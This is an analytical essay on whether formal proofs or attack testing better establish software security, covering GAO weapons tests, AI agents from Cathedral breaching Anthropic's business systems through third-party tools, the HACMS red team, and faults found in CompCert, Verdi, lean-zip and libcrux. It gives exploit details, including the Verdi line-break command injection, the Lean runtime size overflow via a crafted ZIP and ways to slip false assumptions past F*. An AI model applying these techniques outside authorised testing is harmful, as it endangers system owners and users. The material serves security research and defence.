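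The tests also covered the operators, whose behavior is outside the scope of any proof about software. One team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system, the intrusion alarm went off, but it was always red, so people had stopped looking at it.

Many programme officials had told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never been tested. Officials at one agency offered as evidence a list of the security controls they had installed. Some officials whose systems had done badly objected that the testers had received more information than an enemy would have. The testers answered that a serious enemy would have far more time and money than they did, and that the extra information partly made up for this.

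The most discouraging result is that known weaknesses were left unrepaired. One team found that the programme office had fixed only 1 of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and used the others to take control again. The officials said they had worked out a solution, but that nobody had applied it because of a contractor's error. Another team exploited ten weaknesses that earlier assessments had identified.

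The speed of these break-ins shows that the weaknesses were elementary, and that the programmes' own paperwork had not revealed how serious they were. It is not a measure of how secure the systems were. A Defense Department test official told GAO that the difference between hours and days means little when a determined enemy can spend months or years on a target.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

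In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, had found a way into the business systems of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for weaknesses.

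*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 that draws on the *Washington Post*, gives a fuller account. Cathedral reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and internal chats about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some customers' contact details and basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with its models, or the models' code or weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

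Anthropic also said that Cathedral spent several days attacking the company's own software without success before turning to the commercial tools. If so, the 12-hour figure may leave out most of the effort. But this order of events also supports the testers' argument, since careful work on Anthropic's own programs did not close the route through someone else's.

The two companies disagree about how much the entry matters. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for American companies and said there was a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around the country's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Cathedral said it had kept its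 access to data to the minimum.

Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect, so both have an interest in their own version. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*. According to 凤凰网, Stamos thought that the researchers had found a major problem, that many companies have trouble with outside software, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. That seems fair. The attack proved that the route existed and showed where it led, but it could not show how much a hostile government would have gained there.

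### Three arguments about what proofs can do

Soon after the Multics report, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a philosophical objection to verification. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued that mathematicians don't believe a theorem just because someone has written a proof. Mathematicians read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which exposes mistakes. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody does this with them. They imagine a programmer who returns after some hours to find an enormous verification and the word "VERIFIED", and they ask why that should convince anyone.

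Verifiers answer that a proof assistant checks every line of a proof, however tedious. People then need to examine only the checker, the definitions and the statement of the theorem. They have done so for the best-known projects. Keles notes that seL4 and CompCert went through extensive peer review, that others built verified systems on top of them, and that bugs turned up. This is much like the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought impossible in 1979. But Keles also guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, which strains the old ways of vetting it. If few people read the new specifications, De Millo and colleagues' complaint will apply to them even though machines have checked the proofs.

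The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), arguing that no proof could guarantee how a program would perform on a real computer. He distinguished deductions about an abstract machine from claims about a physical one, as Murray and van Oorschot did three decades later. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to protest that the article misrepresented their field.

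Verifiers reply that they never claimed a proof could guarantee how a physical machine behaves. Engineers calculate the strength of a bridge from a model of steel, and the calculation is useful even though real steel may contain a crack. The seL4 Foundation publishes its assumptions about hardware, and verifiers have had professional attackers test a drone running seL4. Testing has a similar limit, since someone who tests one machine must still infer how another will behave later. Fetzer was right about the limit of proof, but this is a reason to observe the machine in addition to doing the proof.

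Verifiers can partly answer Keles's own objection, that a bug report is easier to check than a claim of verification, by proving facts directly about the compiled program. This reduces what others must take on trust and spares verifiers from modelling each programming language separately. Keles welcomes this but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, because users must still trust models of the processor and of how Linux runs programs. Keles also doubts that a single notion of correctness exists for some software, such as user interfaces.

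Advocates of formal verification can reply that Keles is comparing a small claim with a large one. A bug report is easy to check because it concerns one case. Testers' claim that a system has no serious weaknesses is harder to check than a proof, because an outsider can only rerun the attacks that failed. Keles's argument is therefore strong when the question is whether a system is broken, but much weaker when an owner wants to know whether it is sound.

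### The limits testers admit

Most of the limits come from the agreement that makes a test legal and affordable. Officials told GAO that most weapons tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and outside events shortened one to 41 hours. With so little time, testers look for the easiest way in rather than every weakness. One team could not attack a contractor's network that the weapon relied on, and others had to simulate outside connections. The tests mostly imitated attackers of low or moderate skill, and none that GAO reviewed looked for counterfeit parts.

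Some weaknesses would escape even a long test. One of the trap doors that Karger and Schell planted in Multics opened only for a caller who supplied a particular 72-bit key. At a billion guesses a second, trying every key would take about 150,000 years. They consider authorised hacking "utterly useless" against malicious code of this kind, although Karger was working for an ethical hacking group at IBM when they wrote that. They think such groups find some kinds of weakness that owners can then repair, but that a team's failure to find any doesn't show that the system has none.

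Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* relays advice from the British NCSC that a penetration test should not be an organisation's main way of finding vulnerabilities. The test resembles a financial audit, in which outside auditors check whether the finance team's methods for tracking money every day work. An organisation should look for and fix its own weaknesses all year, then use the test to find out how well it does so. By that standard, the most important finding about the weapon system with 20 known weaknesses was that its programme office had not fixed 19 of them.

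## The case for a small proved core and attack testing of the rest

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Its original mission computer, which handled the radio link and the camera, ran 87,000 lines of C++ on top of Linux, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. Nobody could have proved all of that correct. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) say full correctness proofs can reach about 100,000 lines, and only when experts do them. They also argue that most software doesn't need such a proof. This leads to a third position, which borrows from both verifiers and testers by proving the small part that isolates the other parts from each other and testing the rest by attack.

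Suppose an aircraft's kernel confines every component to its own memory and to a few channels that the designers chose. An intruder who takes over the camera software can then only misuse the camera and send bad data down its channels. If the aircraft can fly safely without the camera, the bugs in the camera software no longer threaten the flight, however many there are. The designers have to trust only the kernel and the few components that handle something critical. The testers can assume that the camera software has been taken over and spend their time on the channels, the settings and the assumptions behind the proof.

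A single flaw in the kernel removes the separation between all the parts, so people who hold this position want the kernel proved and will accept weaker evidence for the rest.

### The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

Governments have long asked for both kinds of evidence. The US Defense Department published the Orange Book, its standard for judging the security of operating systems, in 1983 and revised it in 1985. To reach A1, the highest class, a vendor had to write a mathematical model of the system's security policy and a formal specification of its design, then show by a mix of formal and informal arguments that the two agreed. The vendor also had to match the specification to the source code, by hand if necessary, but did not have to prove anything about the code itself. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recalls that the drafts included a class A2, which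 would have required proof down to the source code. The final version kept A2 only as speculation about the future.

After the formal work, A1 required an attack by a team of at least three testers, two of whom had tested another system before. The testers had the design documents and source code, worked for three to six months, and had to devise at least 25 attacks of their own. They could use the comparison between specification and code to decide where to attack. The system passed only if they found no design flaws and no more than a few correctable mistakes in the code.

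Smith (2001), in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, counts only three products that completed an A1 evaluation: Honeywell's SCOMP, Gemini's GEMSOS and a Boeing local network. They were expensive, didn't support the programming interfaces people were used to, and found no buyers outside a narrow defence market. Digital Equipment cancelled the evaluation of its own candidate, a kernel, in 1990 because, as Lipner reports, the market was too small. Karger, one of the two officers who had broken into Multics, had designed the kernel with Zurko and colleagues to run Digital's standard operating systems in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one real one. By 1990 the government had lowered its target to C2, a class that required no formal methods, under the slogan "C2 by '92".

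Smith also gives figures for LOCK, a government-funded system whose developers aimed to meet or exceed A1. The formal work added about 58% to the cost of the security-critical software and uncovered 68% of the security flaws that the team found in LOCK's critical mechanisms. The developers then turned LOCK into a mail guard, a gateway for email between networks with different levels of secrecy. Only 14% of the flaws they found during that project were of a kind that formal work could detect. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since one is a share of the security flaws in the core and the other is a share of all flaws in a product. But they fit the proposed division of labour, in which proof does best on the core and testing finds most of the flaws elsewhere.

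The Common Criteria, the international successor to the Orange Book, has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). In the current 2022 edition, even EAL1 includes some penetration testing. The strength of the assumed attacker rises from "basic" at EAL2 to "high" at EAL6 and EAL7. Only these top two levels require a formal model of the security policy, and EAL7 adds a formal presentation of the high-level design. A vendor that supplies proofs must therefore still submit its product to penetration testing. According to the standard, EAL7 is practical only for products with tightly focused security functions. ProvenRun, a French company, announced an EAL7 certificate for its ProvenCore operating system and called it the first for any operating system.

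### The HACMS programme

A certificate records that a product met a standard, not what would have happened to the same product without the proof. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, came closer to finding that out with its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. The programme's researchers worked on several vehicles. The best documented are a hobbyist's quadcopter, which all the researchers could study, and the Little Bird, which only people at Boeing could work on directly.

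DARPA hired professional penetration testers as a "red team" to attack the vehicles before and after the changes. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, assumed an attacker who knew everything about a vehicle but had no physical access to it, because one remote attack can hit many vehicles at once. They also assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The red team had the source code and all the design documents. Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that its members sat in on design meetings.

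In six weeks the red team learned how to connect to the unmodified quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the aircraft themselves. Boeing's engineers had been confident about the Little Bird, according to DARPA's online case study *HACMS*. But Cofer and colleagues report that the red team compromised the unmodified version within an hour, through configuration and memory faults that involved other companies' components. Klein, Andronick and colleagues write in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

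### Rebuilding the aircraft

The researchers began with the quadcopter and rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. They wrote much of the new software in Ivory, a language from the company Galois that rules out memory errors and generates ordinary C. Other tools generated the code that connected the parts from a model of the whole design, which the team could check for mistakes. Fisher and colleagues list three properties that the team proved:

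- The software is memory-safe, so attacks that depend on overwriting memory don't work.
- The quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or that lacks valid credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets to the motor controller.

The third property says nothing about messages that never arrive, so an enemy could still jam the radio.

In the programme's second phase, the team made the quadcopter more like a real military aircraft, in which nobody can replace all the old software. They added a mission computer, put seL4 on it and split it into two partitions. One held the verified code, including everything that communicated with the ground. The other held Linux and an unverified camera program.

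Klein and colleagues explain why this arrangement should work. Only one component, which checks and decrypts messages, has a connection to the driver for the flight computer. It also holds the cryptographic keys, and no other component can read its memory. If seL4 enforces these boundaries and the component does its job, an attacker in the camera partition can neither steal the keys nor send commands to the flight computer. (Strictly, the driver has to behave as well, since it could send commands of its own.)

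Boeing's engineers then applied the method to the Little Bird, with some help from the researchers. Klein and colleagues compare the process to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. In simplified form, it had four steps:

1. The engineers put the existing mission software, Linux included, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. This adds no security, because an intruder who gets in still has everything.
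2. They split it into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. The camera software went into a partition of its own.
3. They replaced the most important parts, such as encryption and communication with the ground, with new components that run directly on seL4 without Linux. They wrote these in Ivory.
4. They assessed the whole system by asking what an attacker could do from each part. Someone who took over the network code, for instance, could tamper with packets but not forge a command, because the traffic is encrypted.

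Much of the system remained unproved. The network code was ordinary C. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a correctness proof, and Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified. Ivory guarantees that a program won't corrupt memory, but not that it behaves as intended.

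### What the red team could not do

At the end of the first phase, the red team attacked the rebuilt quadcopter by radio for six weeks and did not get in. At the end of the second phase, it spent another six weeks on both aircraft and again failed to break in remotely. The programme also gave the team root access to the Linux partition, which let it run any code there, but it still could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight of either aircraft. When the team attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight, it wrecked only the camera program.

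In February 2017, the Little Bird helicopter came under cyberattack during an autonomous flight over the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks from these flight tests. In one, a compromised maintenance device plugged into the helicopter's USB socket planted a virus in the data-logging software. In the other, malicious camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, explains that on a helicopter without partitions, the virus spread from the data logger to the camera, which the aircraft used for guidance, and forced the crew to abandon the mission. On the rebuilt helicopter, the virus did not spread beyond the data logger, and the camera software could not change the route.

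These flights impressed people because someone's life depended on the result. They provide less evidence than the six weeks of testing on the ground, when the testers were free to look for a way out rather than demonstrate particular attacks.

In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and invited attendees to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list that the kernel had "predictably" defeated them. The post doesn't say how many people tried, how long they had or what they attempted, so I put little weight on this result compared with six weeks of paid work with the source code.

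### How much the proof contributed

HACMS changed several things at once and had no comparison group. Nobody built the same aircraft with the same partitions on an unverified kernel and gave the red team six weeks to attack it.

Some of the improvement had little to do with seL4. The original quadcopter accepted unencrypted commands, and Fisher and colleagues suspect that its maker cared more about keeping it controllable than about keeping strangers out. Ordinary encryption would have stopped the simplest hijacking. The quadcopter also survived its first six weeks of radio attacks before seL4 was on board. That result was mostly due to authentication and memory-safe code, and Cofer and colleagues place Ivory in the same family as Rust, a language that many programmers use without writing formal proofs.

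There is better evidence for isolation. McKenna describes an attack on a version of the quadcopter without the new partitions. The red team entered over an unprotected Wi-Fi link, took over the Linux machine that ran the camera software, and used a memory fault to reach the encryption keys. They overwrote the keys and replaced the ground station with their own. After the engineers separated the camera from the keys, the same route gave access only to the camera.

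That comparison can't distinguish a proved partition from an unproved one, because an unverified kernel with a few obscure bugs might also have withstood six weeks of attack. seL4 is preferable because its proof also covers attacks the red team never thought of.

Even so, the theorems covered less of these aircraft than some participants implied. The quadcopter's mission computer ran Linux in a virtual machine, using its Arm processor's support for virtualisation. For that configuration, Klein and colleagues list a proof of functional correctness but not the other proofs that existed for simpler Arm systems. The Little Bird's original mission computer had an x86 processor, for which they list no current proof. If Boeing kept that processor, the most famous test of seL4 used a version that the theorems did not cover. The proof would still have helped, because it had removed bugs from code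 that the versions share, but the test result would be evidence for careful engineering more than for a theorem.

Security also depends on the settings, because a system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong entry could create a vulnerability. The team generated the settings automatically, along with proofs that they matched the design. But the proof for the program that loads the settings at start-up covered a model of the program, not its code, and the proofs about communication between components covered only one of several kinds of channel.

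DARPA nevertheless writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. Cofer told reporters in 2017 that the team had proved its systems contained no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. Klein and colleagues are more careful and more accurate in saying that their approach produces a robust system "even without formal proof of its overall security".

Nearly all these accounts come from people who ran the programme, built the software or sold the results. Even the red team's findings come to us through Cofer and colleagues, who quote its final report. The red team wrote that the vehicles were resilient against "most forms of attack" to a degree rare even in hardened systems already in service, and that the testers had found no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified components they assessed in the final phase. The test rules also excluded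 jamming and hardware faults, and treated any command from an authorised user as legitimate. Within those limits, the containment result is strong, because the attackers knew the design, started inside the system and had weeks to get out.

### After HACMS

DARPA says it has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Andronick (2019), a member of the seL4 team, describes an autonomous US Army truck that was vulnerable before the team rebuilt it. Fisher cites a clause in the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act in which Congress told the Defense Department to study the methods HACMS had developed.

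PROVERS, a later DARPA programme, aims to bring the approach to current military products. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes a Collins Aerospace project to put seL4 underneath RapidEdge, the company's software for groups of drones that work together. RapidEdge ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a surveillance mission with several simulated drones, using real computing hardware.

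This is the first of the four steps that Boeing's engineers took with the Little Bird. The kernel controls what goes in and out of the virtual machine, which Cofer counts as a benefit, but an intruder who gets inside has access to all the mission software running there. The demonstration tested whether the drones could still do their job but did not test whether attackers could stop them. Firewalls, a monitor for suspicious behaviour and a separate partition for new software were still future work.

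The project also ran into seL4's limits on multicore processors. RapidEdge needs several cores to run fast enough, but seL4's support for running a separate copy of the kernel on each core was still in development. The team therefore put one part of the software on seL4 and ran the others in the simulator.

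## Whether faults turn up inside verified software

The HACMS red team found no breach in the verified components it assessed, but it had only weeks to attack a whole aircraft. Other testers have examined verified programs directly, using random test generators, months of code reading and, recently, AI agents. Four of their studies, published between 2011 and 2026, give enough detail to show where most of the faults were.

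Any successful attack on a correctly verified program exploits something the proof assumed or left out. The studies can show how often a wrong assumption or an omission lets a faulty program pass verification.

### Six CPU-years against CompCert

Csmith is a program that writes random C programs to test compilers. A tester compiles each one with several compilers, runs the results and compares the outputs. If two compilers agree and a third doesn't, the third is probably wrong. The method works only if every test program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined and must not depend on 52 more that the standard leaves to the compiler.

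In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe three years of testing C compilers. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, the version of GCC that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison so that 1 came out larger than 255.

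One of the 11 was CompCert, the compiler whose output provably behaves like its source. Version 1.6 for PowerPC processors got this function wrong:

`int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }`

In C, `1 && x` is an ordinary signed number, either 0 or 1, whatever the type of `x`. Since −1 is smaller than both, the function should always return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, the result of comparing the two sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. The mistake was in the front end, which translated the C text into the form where the proof began. The proved passes then correctly compiled a program that was already wrong. Yang and colleagues found five more faults like it, all in unverified front-end code, and CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover these conversions.

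Two other faults came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction's 16-bit field for that number is too small to hold it. The model didn't include this limit, so the proof allowed the instruction. The assembler, an unproved program that runs after the compiler, rejected it, so no faulty program came out. The testers also made CompCert crash a handful of times.

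The researchers then spent about six CPU-years (equivalent to one processor running for six years) testing CompCert and could not find a case where the version under development in early 2011 generated wrong code. It was the only compiler they tested with this result.

Among the four studies, this result is the best evidence that formally proved code holds up, because the tests concentrated on the part of CompCert that Leroy had proved. The testers had tuned Csmith to attack a compiler's middle end, which rewrites and optimises the program, and they found faults there in every other compiler they tested. Those compilers served as a comparison group, which HACMS never had. The result has gaps, because Csmith at that time couldn't generate floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers.

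### Faults at the edge of the proof

Researchers have proved the correctness of protocols such as Raft, and also of the code of some distributed systems, which keep the same data on several servers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with verified code, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They were research prototypes of between 20,000 and 54,000 lines, including proofs. The testers read the code, checked whether each bug they found in one system also existed in the others, and built a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network packets and interrupted disk writes.

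"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 faults. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the proved program to the operating system and the network, and nine of these made servers crash or hang. The fault most useful to an attacker was a command injection in Verdi, one of the systems studied. The server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but didn't neutralise those characters in the text that clients sent. A client could ask for a key whose name contained a line break followed by a second command, and the server would run both. It also sent two replies where the client expected one, so every later reply was off by one, and a request for the first key returned the second key's value. The proof didn't rule this out because it concerned how the servers agree on a sequence of commands, and they did agree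 on the sequence that included the injected command.

Three faults were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build program read the verifier's output to check whether a proof had succeeded, but it stopped after the line that gave the number of errors, so it missed the message that followed if the prover had crashed. IronFleet's download paired a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash, and the build program then passed every program, including those that asserted a falsehood.

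The remaining two faults were in specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't require the servers to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that discards duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew about the gap and didn't regard it as a bug. The original program discarded duplicates correctly, and neither specification fault made a running server misbehave.

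The testers looked specifically for protocol faults during more than eight months of work, but found none in the protocols that the three teams had verified. They also reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems in ordinary use. Of the 555 bugs they sampled, 12 were protocol faults, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users to report bugs.

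One of the eleven shim-layer faults doesn't fit the category well. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server crashed while bringing it up to date. The function that collects the missing requests calls itself once for each of them, and it ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. A tool had generated this function from proved code, and the list it was building would have been correct, but the proof did not cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues reasonably assign the fault to the runtime, the support software underneath the program, though the servers would still have crashed, possibly one after another.

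*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a similar experiment by Kiran Gopinathan from April 2026. The target was lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early, then had Claude attack it.

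Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 attack files modelled on past flaws in zlib. After 105,823,818 runs it had found no memory fault in the proved code. It did find two faults elsewhere:

- **The Lean runtime.** To create an array of *n* bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records and reserves the total, without checking that the sum fits in 64 bits. This is the length field fault with a wider field. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes can declare that size for its contents, and the runtime then reserves 23 bytes and reads the file into them with a limit of 2⁶⁴ − 1. Every version of Lean 4 up to that month had the fault, so it was not confined to lean-zip.
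- **The archive parser.** Nobody had proved anything about the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP headers. It passes on the declared size without comparing it with the size of the actual file, and a declared size of several exabytes crashes the program. An ordinary unzip program makes the comparison first.

The parser's missing check also let the crafted file reach the runtime, so the two faults together make a better attack than either alone.

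The proof may deserve less credit than the title of the post suggests. The theorem above covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but an attacker would send a malformed one. Protection against malformed files probably comes as much from the Lean language as from the theorems, and Claude's own assessment credited Lean's type system. The fuzzing also tested for crashes and memory errors, so it would probably have missed a case where the decompressor returned the wrong data without an error.

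### The libcrux dispute

Both of those studies found faults outside the proofs, which themselves held. The fourth study concerns a product whose makers and critics disagree even about what had been proved. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) examined libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which the paper calls "CE Labs". Bernstein (2026) reports in *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* that Firefox and OpenSSH use libcrux, and quotes Cryspen's description of its post-quantum code as "panic free, functionally correct, and secret independent". Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, audits cryptographic software, so both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome.

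Kobeissi lists 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the serious flaws among the nine is in hpke-rs, which encrypts a series of messages and gives each one a number that must never repeat. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) explains that hpke-rs kept this number in a 32-bit counter but checked for exhaustion against 2⁹⁶ − 1, a value no 32-bit counter can reach. In shipped builds, the counter would return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and the numbers would start to repeat. With AES-GCM, a common encryption method, an eavesdropper can use a repeat to recover the key that protects messages against forgery.

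Two other faults were in libcrux's code for checking ML-DSA signatures, a new standard meant to withstand quantum computers. A verifier has to reject any signature containing a number at or above a limit, which is 130,994 at the standard's lowest security setting. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) shows that a programmer had doubled one constant, which raised the limit to 262,066. Since the decoder can't produce a number above 131,072, the check never rejected anything. The other fault was a missing bound on a counter inside the signature. Cryspen fixed both in March 2026, and GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* lists them as vulnerabilities. Bernstein doesn't count them as severe, because neither was reported to let an attacker forge a signature on a message of the attacker's choice.

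Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the first findings a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He points out that using formal verification doesn't make a library free of bugs, and that Cryspen had not yet verified all of libcrux. He says that in project after project the bugs have appeared in platform stubs, wrappers and other unproved parts, while large verified components have had none.

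His main evidence is HACL\*, an older cryptographic library whose code is in Firefox and Linux. Its developers wrote and proved 245,000 lines in F\*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs, and generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from them. Another 1,800 lines of C are unproved stubs. Over nine years of use, most of the bugs were in the stubs, such as in code that handles byte order on different processors. The team twice found a mistake in a specification.

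For comparison, Bernstein cites a count of published vulnerabilities in ordinary cryptographic libraries, with 0.45 per thousand lines added to NSS, the library Firefox uses, and 1.19 for OpenSSL. At the lower rate, adding 135,000 lines would have introduced about 60 vulnerabilities. The comparison is crude, because machine-generated code tends to be bulky and Bhargavan gives no exact count of HACL\*'s bugs. But HACL\* has been in widely used software for nine years, a much longer trial than any of the four studies.

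Bhargavan also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux so far, and that Cryspen would be very interested to hear of one. Kobeissi took this as an invitation. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes three faults in the specification and proofs for ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, and the ML-DSA post added a fourth soon afterwards:

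1. ML-KEM shrinks numbers between 0 and 3,328 to *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand *x*, one multiplies it by 3,329, adds half of 2^*d* so that the result rounds properly, and divides by 2^*d*. The specification added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 and belongs in the shrinking step. With *d* = 1, zero expands to 832 instead of zero.
2. The specification of encryption omitted a conversion and so added numbers in one representation to numbers in another.
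3. A lemma, an intermediate step in a proof, stated that certain 12-bit values fit into a single bit.
4. The model of an Intel multiplication instruction multiplied *x* by *x* when it should have multiplied *x* by *y*.

None of the four faults caused an error in the running code. Symbolic Software confirms that libcrux's Rust code rounds correctly and includes the conversion. The processor multiplies correctly regardless of what the model contains, because the model is not part of the compiled product. Symbolic Software reports no error in the function that the lemma describes, which does return 12-bit values.

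The faults damaged the assurance, but the reason they went undetected is more serious. A developer can tell F\* to "admit" a module, which means accepting its claims without checking them. Cryspen's default build admitted the modules that would have exposed the first three faults, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that checked them in full. Yet Cryspen's status page listed those modules as verified for correctness. This is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's earlier statement that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it.

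Those proofs would have failed if anyone had run them, because correct code can't match an incorrect specification. Even a full run would not have caught the multiplication fault, because Cryspen had stated the instruction's properties as axioms, which F\* accepts without proof, and had hidden the faulty definition from the solver.

Bhargavan's sentence about the verified code therefore holds up if it means the Rust code that runs, but not as a description of what customers were getting, because nobody had checked the proofs for some modules listed as verified. Kobeissi is right about that, and the unchecked proofs matter more to a buyer than the count of 13. Kobeissi also complains that the reply did not address four of the first six vulnerabilities, including the repeating counter, and that Cryspen blocked Symbolic Software's account and closed its proposed fixes before adopting them.

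A fault from May 2026 could still change the conclusion about faults in verified code. GCVE's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) records that libcrux's ML-DSA code for Intel's AVX2 instructions mishandled one case in the function `use_hint`. An attacker who had generated a malicious key could make the verifier accept an invalid signature. The package's documentation, docs.rs' *libcrux-ml-dsa 0.0.7*, describes the AVX2 code for field arithmetic as formally verified. If that description included `use_hint`, the fault was in running code that Cryspen had presented as proved, but the GCVE entry doesn't establish whether it did.

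Kobeissi has since examined hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into F\*. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* presents five small programs that Kobeissi wrote to show how the proved model can differ from the running program or miss something important about it. In one, the model assumes that a sum too large for its type stops the program, as it does in test builds, but in release builds the sum silently wraps round. In another, the programmer inserts a false assumption, after which F\* will accept almost anything. F\* passed three of the five in full. The programs are demonstrations, not faults in libcrux, but a malicious contributor could use the same tricks.

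### Where the faults lay

The table sorts the faults from all four studies by location. "Interface" means code that connects proved code to something else, and "unproved part" means an unproved component with its own function. The split between these two categories is approximate for libcrux and hpke-rs. Fonseca and colleagues put the CompCert total at 11, so the handful of crashes would be three.

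| Location of the fault | CompCert | Three distributed systems | lean-zip | libcrux and hpke-rs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification, including models of the processor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Interface | 0 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| Runtime or tools | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Unproved part | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| The proof itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes, location not reported | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
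| Total | 11 | 16 | 2 | 13 | 42 |

None of the 39 faults with a known location involved code violating a property that its checked proof covered. Verdi's stack overflow comes closest, but that proof didn't cover memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues offer a good explanation for this. One coding mistake is enough to cause a fault in ordinary software, but in a proved component a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier must also hide the one in the code. Independent mistakes seldom match. In libcrux, the specification was wrong about rounding and the code was right, so a checked proof would have revealed the disagreement.

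The two mistakes aren't always independent, though. When HACL\*'s team found the errors in its specifications, it had to change the code as well as the proofs, because the proofs had worked as intended and ensured that the code matched the faulty specifications. A wrong specification is therefore more dangerous in a project that checks its proofs than in one that doesn't, which is a good reason to test specifications separately.

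Some of the pattern surely reflects where people looked. Kobeissi was looking for gaps between Cryspen's claims and its proofs and found them largely by reading, so the libcrux study is weak evidence about how well proved code withstands attack. Gopinathan's fuzzers reached the proved code, but they ran for less than a day and could detect only some kinds of fault. Fonseca and colleagues searched the proved protocols for months. They concentrated on source code and specifications and acknowledge that they may have undercounted faults in other trusted components, so this bias would hide faults outside the proof rather than inside it.

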